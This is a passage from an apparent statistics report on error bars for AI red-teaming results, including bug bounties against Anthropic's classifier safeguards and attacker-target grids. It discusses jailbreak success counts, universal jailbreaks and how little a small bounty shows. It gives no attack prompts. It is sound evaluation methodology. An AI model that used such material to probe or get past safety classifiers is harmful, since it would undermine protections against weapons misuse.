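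This works only if blocks are much longer than the distance over which outcomes are correlated. Suppose the correlation between two outcomes is 0.9 for neighbouring queries, 0.9² for queries two apart, and so on, so it is almost zero for queries 50 apart. The table compares the block jackknife's standard error (the square root of its average variance estimate) with the true one for 1,000 queries.

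| Block length | Blocks | Standard error, as a share of the true value | t multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 23% | 1.96 |
| 10 | 100 | 62% | 1.98 |
| 50 | 20 | 90% | 2.09 |
| 100 | 10 | 95% | 2.26 |
| 200 | 5 | 98% | 2.78 |

Short blocks fail because they aren't independent, since outcomes near the end of one block resemble those at the start of the next. Long blocks reduce this problem, but there are few of them, which makes the variance estimate noisy. Here, blocks of 50 to 100 queries are a reasonable compromise. An analyst who doesn't know how long the correlation lasts can try several block lengths and see whether the standard error levels off.

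If the learning is permanent, the estimated standard error won't level off as the blocks get longer. Suppose the contractor fails on the first 400 queries, then finds a method that works half the time and uses it for the other 600. The overall success rate is 0.30. Leaving out one query at a time gives a standard error of about 0.015, compared with 0.027 for blocks of 10 and 0.083 for blocks of 100. If the discovery could equally well have come at any point in the 1,000 queries, the true standard error over repeated studies would be about 0.14. The team needs more attackers to estimate how much the timing of discoveries varies, because the log contains only one discovery, however it is divided.

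Research on switchback experiments, which repeatedly turn a treatment on and off for a whole system, relies on a similar condition. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) assumes that the influence of past treatments fades exponentially, and shows that discarding the observations just after each switch greatly reduces the error. A red team that moves one attacker back and forth between two models could discard the first few queries after each move. That would remove short-lived effects, but not the effect of learning a method on one model and then using it on the other.

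The definition of a session matters for the same reason. Mulla and colleagues start a new session whenever a user pauses for more than five minutes, which produces about three sessions per user per challenge. People remember what they learned before a break, so these sessions are not independent.

### Methods that spread between people

The jackknife over people assumes that different people's results are independent. This assumption fails when someone finds a method and others reuse it after learning it from a forum, leaderboard or published paper. If the study were repeated, someone might discover the method earlier, later or not at all, and many people's success rates would change together.

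Suppose there are G people with the same number of queries, the variance of a person's observed success rate is s², and any two people's rates have a correlation of c. The true variance of the overall rate is

s²[1 + (G − 1)c]/G,

while the jackknife estimate averages s²(1 − c)/G. Sharing raises the true variance but lowers the estimate, because the jackknife measures only how much people differ from one another. With 50 people and a correlation of 0.05, the jackknife standard error is too small by a factor of 1.9. With 200 people, the factor is 3.4. Recruiting more people who share the same methods therefore makes the error bar more misleading.

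Competition data contain some evidence of reuse. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks with nearly identical text and found five templates that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks across 21 scenarios, all from one user, and three other groups also came from one user each. Leaving out one person at a time handles those four groups correctly. The fifth group had 19 attacks from nine users, so its template would stay in the data whichever user was left out. Those nine users may have copied one another or started from the same publicly known technique, and in either case their results would be correlated.

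Shared learning can also bias comparisons between models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that OpenAI's o3 joined its contest late, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, because participants had already had weeks to develop methods on other models. The second phase of *LLMail-Inject* limited reuse with a filter that blocked first-phase attacks and paraphrases of them.

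To group attempts by method, an analyst needs the following fields for each attempt:

- an identifier for the person or team, and one for the session
- a timestamp, to show who used a method first
- the target model and its version, the scenario and any defences
- the full text of the attempt, to detect near-copies
- a method label, and the source of the method if the attacker adapted it from someone else

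Few datasets have all of these. The 2022 dataset includes full transcripts, worker identifiers and each worker's short description of the plan, but no timestamps or session identifiers, so an analyst could find similar attacks by different workers but couldn't tell who made them first. *LLMail-Inject* records the team, time, level and text, but its strategy labels have only three broad categories. Dziemian and colleagues use 27 strategies and assign about four to each attempt, so the labels overlap and can't serve as separate clusters.

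If the data identify the method used in each attempt, the analyst can link any two people who used the same method, treat each linked group as one cluster, and estimate the standard error by leaving out one group at a time. This is cautious because people in a group may also have tried their own ideas. If one popular method links nearly everyone into a single large cluster, the data can't provide a standard error for a repeat of the exercise in which people discover different methods. The team can still report a success rate for attackers who know the methods available at the time.

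Organizers can avoid this by randomly dividing participants into, say, ten groups that can't communicate, each with its own forum and leaderboard. A variance estimate computed by leaving out one group at a time would include the luck of who discovers what. Deming used ten subsamples in a similar way for telephone repairs. The estimate would not include the effect of methods that were public before the contest began.

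## A bug bounty: a handful of successes in hundreds of thousands of queries

Large red-teaming contests collect thousands of successful attacks, but a bounty on a well-defended system may find only one or two. Anthropic has run several such bounties, paying outsiders to get past its classifiers, models that monitor a chatbot's traffic and block dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four versions of this defence. The previous-generation system has separate classifiers for prompts and responses. The exchange classifier reads each response together with its prompt. The two-stage system adds a classifier that uses less compute to screen all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The production system does the first screening with a probe that reads the protected model's internal activations.

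| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The paper gives the counts and rates but no intervals. The intervals in the last column and the p-values that follow were calculated for this report from those counts.

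### What the rate counts

Each campaign gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer passes if a grading model finds that it contains at least half as much of the expected detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. A high-risk vulnerability is a single attack that gets passing answers to at least six of the eight questions. Attacks that get five or fewer are not counted, so the rate measures how often effort produces a serious attack, not the chance that a query gets a harmful answer.

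The denominator includes only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifier. This removes people who joined the bounty to get free access to the model, but it also makes the denominator depend on the classifier. If a more sensitive classifier pushed some casual users over the 5% threshold and added 50,000 of their queries, the production rate would fall from 0.0051 to 0.0040 even if the number of successful attacks stayed the same. Queries from an attacker who rarely triggers the classifier could also be excluded from the denominator.

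### Exact intervals for a rare count

When each of n queries has a tiny, independent chance p of producing a vulnerability, the number of vulnerabilities follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ = np. The probability of exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!.

An exact 95% interval follows the same rule as the Clopper–Pearson interval, with Poisson probabilities in place of binomial ones. For the production system, with k = 1, the chance of one or more vulnerabilities is 2.5% at the lower limit and the chance of one or fewer is 2.5% at the upper limit, so the limits solve

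1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, which gives μ = 0.025, and

e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025, which gives μ = 5.57.

Dividing both limits by 198 thousand queries gives an interval of 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. The upper limit is more than 200 times the lower one, and the interval contains the estimated rates of all three other systems.

### Comparing two rare rates

A comparison between two systems needs its own test, and J. Przyborowski and H. Wilenski published the standard one in 1940. Suppose two systems have the same rate λ and receive t₁ and t₂ queries. The counts are then Poisson with means λt₁ and λt₂, and their total N is Poisson with mean λ(t₁ + t₂). Dividing the joint probability of the two counts by the probability of the total gives

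P(k of the N fall in the first campaign) = C(N, k) π^k (1 − π)^(N − k), where π = t₁/(t₁ + t₂).

The unknown rate λ cancels, leaving a binomial distribution. If the systems are equally robust, each vulnerability falls in a given campaign with probability equal to that campaign's share of the queries.

The production and last-generation campaigns found 14 vulnerabilities between them, and production had 198/893, or 22%, of the queries. With equal rates, it would have had 3.1 of the 14 on average. The probability of one or none is

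0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ = 0.15.

This is a one-sided p-value, which counts only results that favour the production system. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the exchange classifier against the last generation (2 against 13) and 0.11 for the two-stage system (5 against 13).

The estimated ratio of the production rate to the last-generation rate is 0.27. Converting the exact binomial interval for the share into an interval for the ratio gives 0.006 to 1.8, or anything from a reduction of more than 99% to an increase of 80%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production system had the lowest successful attack rate of any approach the company has tested, and that the exchange classifier cut successful attempts by more than half. Both claims accurately describe the observed rates but don't reliably estimate the underlying difference.

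The production campaign was too small to show much else. Even with no vulnerabilities, the p-value would have been 0.04. If the campaign had been four times as long and had found vulnerabilities at the same rate, four in total, the p-value would have been 0.013. Small counts also make the result sensitive to grading. If the graders had accepted one more borderline attack on the production system, the p-value would have been 0.32 instead of 0.15.

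The evidence is stronger for exchange classifiers as a group. The three newer systems all judge responses in the context of their prompts, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Comparing that with 13 in 695,000 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.045. This is some evidence of an improvement, but an analyst might choose this grouping only after seeing the counts, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09.

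Doubling the one-sided value is only one way to get a two-sided p-value. *exactci* (Fay, 2026) compares 2 events in 17,877 units of exposure with 10 in 20,000. R's standard function gives a p-value of 0.042 by adding up the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the observed one. Doubling the one-sided value gives 0.061, and the matching interval includes a ratio of 1. With counts this low, a team should pick its method before looking at the data.

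### Why resampling fails

The jackknife and the bootstrap learn about variation from differences between participants, so if nobody succeeds, both report a standard error of zero.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public demo in which 339 people tried to get a classifier-guarded model to answer eight questions, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Bootstrapping the participants at that point would have given an interval from 0 to 0, yet four people got through in the last two days. One of them used what the company judged to be a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that worked across the questions.

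With one success, everything depends on the participant who found it. Suppose G participants each send the same number of queries, and the overall rate is R. Leaving out the successful participant gives a rate of 0. Leaving out anyone else gives RG/(G − 1), because the same success is now spread over fewer queries. The mean of the leave-one-out rates is R, so the jackknife variance is

[(G − 1)/G] × [R² + (G − 1) × R²/(G − 1)²] = R².

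The standard error equals the estimate, whether the bounty had 20 participants or 2,000. For the production system, the usual interval of about two standard errors either side of the estimate would run from −0.005 to 0.015 per thousand.

The bootstrap is little better. In about 37% of resamples the successful participant doesn't appear, and the rate is zero. In 98% of resamples that person appears three times or fewer, so the percentile interval runs from 0 to 3/198, or 0.015. The exact upper limit is almost twice as high. If campaigns of this size found four vulnerabilities on average, 9% of them would find one or none, and both methods would then give an interval entirely below the true rate.

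The Poisson interval avoids this because its width comes from an assumed distribution instead of the observed differences between people. That makes it usable with a count of one or zero, but it is right only if the assumed distribution is, which includes the assumption that successes are independent.

### The missing participant counts

Vulnerabilities in a bounty probably cluster by participant. For successes this rare, the design effect takes a simple form. Suppose each participant sends m queries and has a personal success rate, with mean λ and a standard deviation of c times the mean. The variance of one participant's count is mλ + c²(mλ)². Without differences between people it would be mλ, so

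design effect = 1 + c² × mλ,

where mλ is the average number of successes per participant. If a share s of participants can succeed, all at the same rate, and the rest never do, c² is (1 − s)/s.

The next table applies this to the 13 last-generation vulnerabilities for some invented numbers of participants.

| Participants | 20% can succeed | 5% can succeed | 1% can succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 13.9 |
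| 200 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

The design effect could be negligible or very large, and the published totals aren't enough to tell which. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many people took part in each campaign or how many found the vulnerabilities. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, an earlier paper on the same defence, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that they invited 405 people to a bounty, of whom about 183 were active, and received 113 reports.

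If the paper had listed vulnerabilities by participant, a reader could estimate the design effect directly. As long as no one sent a large share of the queries, it is roughly the sum of the squared counts divided by the sum of the counts. Suppose seven people found the 13 vulnerabilities, with counts of 5, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The squares sum to 39, and the design effect is 39/13 = 3. Dividing both the successes and the queries by 3 leaves the rate unchanged but widens the interval for the last-generation system from 0.010–0.032 to 0.005–0.046. (Software can compute exact Poisson limits for fractional counts, as the Korn–Graubard method does for binomial ones.)

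For the production system, which had one success, the same formula always gives 1²/1 = 1. A single success cannot show whether successes cluster, so the analyst would have to take a design effect from a campaign with more successes. A design effect of 3 would raise the production system's upper limit from 0.028 to about 0.066 per thousand. A design effect of only 2 would also weaken the combined comparison of the three newer systems with the last generation, giving it a one-sided p-value above 0.1. Methods shared between participants would add correlation that even a list of counts by person could not reveal.

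### What changed between campaigns

Sampling error aside, the four campaigns differed in more than the defence:

- **Protected model.** The last-generation classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange and two-stage systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- **Rewards.** Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the two-stage and production systems, the maximum was $35,000, with higher rewards for universal attacks, lower ones for narrower attacks and a bonus for more detailed answers.
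- **Questions.** Before the two-stage campaign, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones with their grading rubrics for practice.
- **Access.** In the first two campaigns participants spent API credits on their queries. In the last two, queries used no credits.

These changes could bias the comparison in either direction. Practice questions and larger rewards should help attackers, which would make the newer systems look worse than they are. Free queries could make the newer systems look better, because people who don't have to ration queries may send more per idea, which enlarges the denominator. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of model between the first two campaigns matters little, since earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. That is plausible, but their argument doesn't cover the other changes.

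Campaign length may matter too. The Poisson model assumes that a query is as likely to succeed on the first day as on the last. In the public demo, all four successes came in the last two days of the week. If success had been equally likely at any time, the chance of that would have been (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%. People needed time to work through the questions and develop their attacks. A short campaign may therefore have a lower success rate per query than a long one against the same system, and the production campaign had the fewest queries of the four campaigns.

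Counting hours instead of queries would also introduce uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the production campaign took 1,736 hours, by counting the five-minute periods in which each participant was active. Sharma and colleagues used the same approach for the earlier bounty, choosing the length of the periods to match the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. They bootstrapped the survey respondents to get an interval for the total, then repeatedly split the respondents into two groups to test whether intervals fitted on one group contained the other group's total. To reach 90% coverage, they had to use the 0.05th and 99.95th percentiles of the bootstrap distribution, which would normally give a 99.9% interval. The calibrated estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

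### The other evidence of robustness

Besides the vulnerability rate, Cunningham and colleagues report how long participants said their attacks took to develop. The one production vulnerability took 30 hours, the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But a minimum tends to fall as the number of vulnerabilities rises. If discovery times followed the same exponential distribution for every system, with a mean of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 discoveries would take 2.3 hours on average and the fastest of one would take 30. The longer minimum therefore largely reflects the low count. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the rate because the other measures depend more heavily on the amount of red teaming.

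Average times don't show a steady improvement. The mean was 33 hours for vulnerabilities in the two-stage system, while the only attack on the exchange classifier to get all eight questions answered took 100 hours.

The absence of universal jailbreaks is more relevant to the danger the classifiers are meant to prevent, since someone trying to build a weapon would need help with many steps. Four attacks got the last-generation system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and none did so on the production system. But the last-generation campaign had most of the queries, so all four would fall in it 37% of the time even if the two systems were equally vulnerable. A bounty can also miss universal jailbreaks. No participant found an attack that got the two-stage system to answer all its questions in detail, but experts working outside the bounty did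 find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A comparison on stored attacks has much more data. Cunningham and colleagues ran several classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, all from people whose exchanges had not been used in training. Combining the probe with a small classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, beating a pair of classifiers that uses more compute. Every classifier was tested on the same exchanges, so differences in the attackers' skill or effort can't explain the result. They chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which favours the combinations slightly, although equal weights did nearly as well for the best one. The comparison is good evidence that the components of the production system work well against known attacks, but weaker evidence about attackers who adapt to the new defence, which the bounty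 was meant to test.

### The rule of three

When a study has no successes, the estimated rate is zero and only an upper limit is informative. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about exact intervals for harmful outputs: with none observed, the lower limit is just zero. To find the upper limit, suppose the true rate is p. The chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

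(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. This limit is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval, with 2.5% in each tail, would have an upper limit of about 3.7/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications. With 30 trials, the rule gives 10.0% and the exact calculation gives 9.5%.

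The production system had no universal jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, which gives an upper limit of 3/198, or 0.015, per thousand queries. The estimated rate for the last-generation system was 4/695, or 0.006, per thousand, so the data don't rule out a production rate two and a half times that.

That doesn't mean the production system is probably worse, because the limit for one system is deliberately pessimistic while the figure for the other is a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three to compare interventions can mix methods in this way and produce incoherent assessments. The conditional test treats both systems alike, so its result of 0.37 is the one to use for the comparison. The paper also warns that pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such limits. For example, adding the 95% upper limits for ten kinds of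 attack gives a total far more cautious than a 95% limit.

The rule also works with participants as the trials. None of the 183 active participants in Sharma and colleagues' bounty found a universal jailbreak, so the upper limit on the share of similar people who would find one under the same conditions is 3/183, or 1.6%. This limit allows for correlation between one person's queries, but not between people. It also depends on excluding one report, which appeared to describe a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in how they had deployed the classifiers. Excluding it makes sense for a claim about the classifiers, but a claim about the deployed system should include it, which gives an estimate of 1 in 183 with a two-sided upper limit of about 3%.

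### How much a clean result can show

Kaur turns the rule of three around and asks how large a test must be for a clean result to mean something. Kaur defines false certification as an unsafe system passing with no harmful outputs, which has a probability of (1 − p)^n when the true harm rate is p. Keeping that probability below 5% requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

At a harm rate of 1%, this is 298.07, so the test needs 299 prompts. At 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Seven of the eight benchmarks Kaur reviewed have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100. A clean benchmark result can therefore be good evidence against common failures but only weak evidence against rare ones.

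Passing 299 prompts is stronger evidence against a 1% harm rate than it is for any particular lower rate. A system with a 0.5% rate would pass 22% of the time and one with a 1% rate would pass 5% of the time, so a pass is only 4.5 times as likely at the lower rate. Kaur calculates that raising this ratio to ten would take 458 prompts.

The figure of 299 assumes independent prompts. Suppose instead that a benchmark has 300 prompts, 25 from each of 12 templates, with a correlation of 0.1 within templates. If the average harm rate is 1%, a template has an 88% chance of producing no harmful outputs under the beta-binomial model, compared with 78% if its prompts were independent. The chance that all 12 templates produce none is 0.8836¹² = 23%, so the false-certification probability is more than four times the intended 5%. Getting it below 5% would take 25 templates, or 625 prompts.

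Multiplying 299 by the design effect of 3.4 gives about 1,000 prompts, which is more than this model requires. The chance of seeing no successes depends on the whole distribution, and a design effect describes only variance. Models with the same correlation could therefore require different numbers of prompts.

The assumption is much less realistic for a bounty. Kaur argues that when an expert adapts each query to the last response, the whole campaign is one trial, and an independent repetition would start with a different operator and no shared information. *Cortex* applies the same rule to automated attacks on coding agents, counting a multi-step adaptive attack as one trial with a fixed budget. By this standard, the production bounty's 198,000 queries count as no more trials than there were participants, and possibly fewer if participants shared methods.

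A small number of trials can still be strong evidence if each one is good at finding weaknesses. In Kaur's example, a campaign breaks an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single failed campaign then favours the acceptable system by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to favour a harm rate of 0.05% over 0.1% as strongly. The 90% is hard to know because measuring it requires running the same campaign on a system with a known weakness. The last-generation bounty is a rough version of this check, since it found four attacks that got answers to every question. But it had three and a half times as many queries as the production bounty, and different questions and rewards.

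If each participant counts as one trial, Kaur's threshold for ruling out a 1% chance of success per participant is 299 independent participants. The bounty that Sharma and colleagues describe had 183 active participants. If 1% of such people could find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 would have a 16% chance of including none of them. The public demo had 339 participants, which is above the threshold, and one of them succeeded.

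## Attacker and target grids: results that share models and judges

A language model can play the attacker as well as the target, so a team can test every attacker against every target without recruiting anyone. The results form a grid, with one row per attacker and one column per target. Results in the same row share an attacker and results in the same column share a target, which statisticians call crossed dependence. The earlier advice to leave out the largest group that a repeat of the study would redraw works only when groups nest, as attempts do within prompts. Attackers don't nest within targets, so neither rows nor columns are independent clusters.

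*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) covers more than 500 attacker-target pairs from 22 attackers and 27 targets. The revised version, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), covers more than 600 pairs from 22 attackers and 29 targets. In both versions, a pair's ASR is the share of 50 harmful HarmBench requests for which at least one of about 25 attempts succeeded. If a pair was tested with several attack methods, the analysis uses the highest rate.

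### The fitted curve and its error bars

The study relates ASR to the capability gap between attacker and target. It measures capability by the score on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro and converts each score s to log-odds, logit(s) = ln[s/(1 − s)]. The gap δ is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line through the results of all its attackers:

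logit(ASR) = kδ + b.

The typical line had k = 1.5 and b = −0.7 in the first version, and k = 1.73 and b = −0.79 in the revised one. Both leave out four early Llama models, which were much harder to attack than one would expect from their scores. With the first pair of values, an attacker succeeds on 33% of requests against an equally capable target, and on 10% if the target is ahead by one unit of log-odds.

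The slope is better supported than the intercept. In the published table of separate fits, the 23 remaining targets have a median slope of 1.45, close to the first version's figure, but a median intercept of about +1.2. That intercept would put the success rate against an equally capable target at 77%.

To estimate uncertainty, Panfilov and colleagues bootstrap each target separately, drawing its attackers with replacement and refitting the line each time. They then combine the targets' predictions with equal weight, treating the targets as independent datasets. But all the targets face the same attackers, so an attacker that is unusually effective for its MMLU-Pro score raises the same part of the curve for nearly every target. An error bar for the typical slope should therefore come from a bootstrap that resamples the targets and draws one set of attackers for all of them.

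In the published checks, about 5% of the observed rates on average fell outside their 95% prediction intervals, though 48% did for one Llama 2 model. The curve for the Qwen2.5 family also predicted results for newer closed models that weren't used to fit it. These checks support the general shape of the relationship, but they don't measure how much the typical slope would change with other attackers and targets.

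### Why 500 pairs are not 500 results

The simplest summary of a grid is its mean ASR. Write the result for attacker a and target t as

y = μ + α_a + τ_t + ε_at,

where μ is the mean over all possible pairs, α_a is the attacker's advantage over the average attacker, τ_t is the target's extra vulnerability, and ε_at is everything specific to the pair, including sampling noise. Let these effects be independent, with variances σ²a, σ²t and σ²e. The mean of a complete grid with A attackers and T targets contains the average of A attacker effects, the average of T target effects and the average of AT pair effects. Its variance is therefore

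σ²a/A + σ²t/T + σ²e/(AT).

With 20 attackers, 25 targets and every component equal to 0.02, this is

0.00100 + 0.00080 + 0.00004 = 0.00184,

which gives a standard error of 0.043. An analyst who treated the 500 pairs as independent would divide the total variance of one result, 0.06, by 500 and get a standard error of 0.011. The design effect is about 15, so the 500 pairs are worth about 33 independent ones.

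Leaving out one attacker at a time, with its whole row, gives a standard error of 0.032. This is still too small because every attacker faced the same 25 targets. If those targets happen to be unusually weak, all the rows rise together, and the differences between rows don't change. Leaving out one target at a time gives 0.029, which is too small for the same reason, since every target faced the same attackers. The one-way method assumes that clusters are uncorrelated with one another, which MacKinnon and colleagues call crucial, and a grid violates that assumption whether the analyst clusters by attacker or by target.

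The formula also helps with planning. With 20 attackers, adding targets cannot bring the standard error below 0.032. Adding 25 targets doubles the grid to 1,000 pairs and gives a standard error of 0.038, while a grid of 32 attackers and 32 targets has about as many pairs and gives 0.036. Repeating the tests within each pair reduces only the smallest term in the formula.

Every attacker-target pair faced the same 50 requests, so the requests are a third grouping. If their difficulty varies with variance σ²p, they add σ²p/50 to the variance of the grid mean for any claim about new requests. Panfilov and colleagues reran one attack method on 50 requests from another dataset, ClearHarm, and every attacker had a higher success rate on them. The correlation between capability and success was about as strong as before, at 0.62 compared with 0.67. The choice of requests therefore seems to affect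 the average rate much more than the trend.

### Two-way clustering and the two-way jackknife

Two-way clustering adds the variance from leaving out attackers to the variance from leaving out targets, then subtracts the part that both include. In the grid of 500 pairs, that part is the pair-specific term, 0.00004, so the total is 0.00104 + 0.00084 − 0.00004 = 0.00184, which is correct.

The invented grid below is small enough to work through by hand. Each entry is an ASR in per cent.

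| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Attacker 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Attacker 3 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Attacker 4 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Mean | 25 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 47.5 |

The two-way jackknife has three steps:

1. Leave out one attacker at a time, with its whole row, and apply the jackknife variance formula to the four resulting means. This gives 56.25, or a standard error of 7.5 points.
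2. Do the same with the targets and their columns. This gives 93.75, or 9.7 points.
3. Estimate the overlap and subtract it. Taking the row and column means out of each entry leaves residuals whose squares sum to 300. Dividing by 3 × 3 degrees of freedom and then by 16 pairs gives 2.1.

The total variance is 147.9, so the standard error is 12.2 points. Treating the 16 entries as independent would give 5.6. With only four attackers and four targets, the t multiplier should be about 3.18. The resulting interval runs from 9% to 86%, so the 16 results provide very little information about models in general.

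The usual formula in econometrics subtracts a larger overlap, the variance computed as if every entry were independent. Here that variance is 31.25, and subtracting it lowers the standard error to 10.9. The larger overlap is right for a sparse grid, where each attacker faces only a few of the targets. Differences between attackers then partly reflect which targets they faced, so the first step also includes some target effects, and the second some attacker effects. In a complete grid these effects cancel, so there is less to subtract.

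Subtraction can also produce a negative variance estimate when the grid is small and the effects are weak. For a complete grid, one can simply skip the subtraction, which in the example raises the standard error only from 12.16 to 12.25.

For success per query, the analyst recomputes the ratio of totals each time instead of averaging the entries.

In the Panfilov grid, the open models also appear as both attackers and targets. Capable models tend to be better attackers and harder targets, so in a sample with many capable models, the better attackers raise the grid mean while the harder targets lower it. The ordinary two-way standard error for that mean may therefore be too large. Leaving out a model in both roles at once would account for any link between its attacking and defending ability.

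### Resampling rows and columns

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studies a method for bootstrapping a grid. The method draws attackers and targets separately, each with replacement, and keeps the result for each pairing of a drawn attacker and a drawn target. If an attacker is drawn twice and a target three times, their result counts six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) recommends the same method for experiments in which many participants respond to a shared set of items.

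The pigeonhole bootstrap tends to overestimate the variance. In a complete grid, it counts the pair-specific variance three times: once when it redraws rows, once when it redraws columns, and once for the combination. For the grid of 500 pairs, that would raise the standard error only from 0.043 to 0.044. In large sparse grids, Owen shows that the estimated variance is close to

[(νa + 2)σ²a + (νt + 2)σ²t + 3σ²e]/N,

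where N is the number of pairs, νa is the average number of pairs that share a given pair's attacker (counting the pair itself), and νt is the same for targets. The correct variance has νa, νt and 1 in place of the three multipliers. Suppose a team tests 500 pairs drawn from 100 attackers and 100 targets, with five pairs for each model, and every component is again 0.02. The true standard error is 0.021 and the pigeonhole bootstrap gives 0.026. Owen points out that subtracting twice the naive variance removes the excess.

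*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) cites a proof by Peter McCullagh in 2000 that no exact bootstrap exists for crossed random effects. The two-way formula for a complete grid is still unbiased under the model above, but an analyst who wants to bootstrap a more complicated statistic, such as the typical slope k, has to accept an approximation. Owen and Eckles extend the bootstrap to any number of groupings, so a red team could resample attackers, targets and requests together. They find that it usually overestimates the variance.

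### Models from the same family

The two-way methods still assume that attackers are independent of one another and that targets are too. The 22 attackers come from five families: seven Qwen2.5 models, seven from the Llama 3 generation, three Llama 2 models, three from Mistral and two Vicuna models. Models in one family share much of their training data and safety training. The families also overlap, because these Vicuna models are built on Llama 2.

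Targets from the same family tend to have similar published intercepts. The three Llama 2 models range from −4.2 to −2.9, and the seven Qwen2.5 models from 1.3 to 3.0. Across the 22 open targets, the intracluster correlation within families is about 0.83, though five families are too few to estimate it well. The intercepts already adjust for the capability gap, so the correlation between raw success rates could differ.

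Averaged over the 22 models, family size is (7² + 7² + 3² + 3² + 2²)/22 ≈ 5.5. With ρ = 0.83, the design effect is 4.7, so the 22 models count as about five independent ones. Even with ρ = 0.5, they would count as about seven.

For a claim about new families, the analyst should leave out one whole family at a time in each direction of the grid. Five families leave only four degrees of freedom, so the interval will be wide and the variance estimate unreliable. Adding one model from a developer not yet in the grid would help more than testing another size of Qwen2.5, which would do little.

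### Mixed-effects models

Instead of resampling, an analyst can estimate the variance components directly with a mixed-effects model. Effects that the analyst wants to estimate individually are fixed, and effects that stand for a wider population are random. Mandujano Reyes treats the language models as fixed and the questions as random, which suits a leaderboard. For a claim about attackers and targets in general, both would be random:

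logit(p_at) = μ + α_a + τ_t + ε_at,

where p_at is the probability of success for one request. A family effect can go in as another random term. The model copes with missing pairs and unequal numbers of requests, and shows how much of the variation comes from attackers, targets and particular combinations.

The price is a longer list of assumptions:

- The effects usually follow normal distributions, and the effects of different attackers are independent unless the model includes whatever they share.
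- The correlation within a group is the same for every pair of its members. Mandujano Reyes notes that the clustered formula doesn't need this assumption, so a large disagreement between the two methods is a warning sign.
- The model contains the right terms. In Mandujano Reyes's own first attempt on MMLU-Pro, the only random effect was the subject category, and the benefit of pairing disappeared. Adding an effect for each question restored it.

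The software can also fail without an obvious error. In an early version of Mandujano Reyes's simulation, the fitted model estimated the variance between clusters as exactly zero, although the clusters differed. Its standard errors were therefore the same as those of a model with no clustering.

A logistic model also estimates a different quantity from the grid mean. If μ is −2 and the random effects have a combined standard deviation of 2, the typical pair has a success rate of 12%, but the average over all pairs is 22% because a few pairs with very high success rates pull it up. To estimate that average, a team has to average the predicted probabilities over the random effects.

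HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for analysing AI evaluations, uses Bayesian versions of these models. Putting prior distributions on the effects and their variances helps keep estimates stable when data are scarce. *LearnLM* (2024), on Google's AI tutor, used a similar approach because each participant tried each system several times and each expert rated each system several times. But priors can't make up for having too few groups. With five model families, the estimated variance between families will depend heavily on the prior, so the analyst should report how the results change under other reasonable priors.

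### When the models are a fixed list

Many evaluations don't need to resample models. A company choosing between three chatbots can treat them as a fixed list, so the target term drops out of the variance. In the grid of 500 pairs, fixing the targets leaves a standard error of 0.032 for a claim about new attackers. If the attackers are also a fixed list, such as the tools the company runs before every release, the only remaining sources of variance are the requests and the randomness of the responses.

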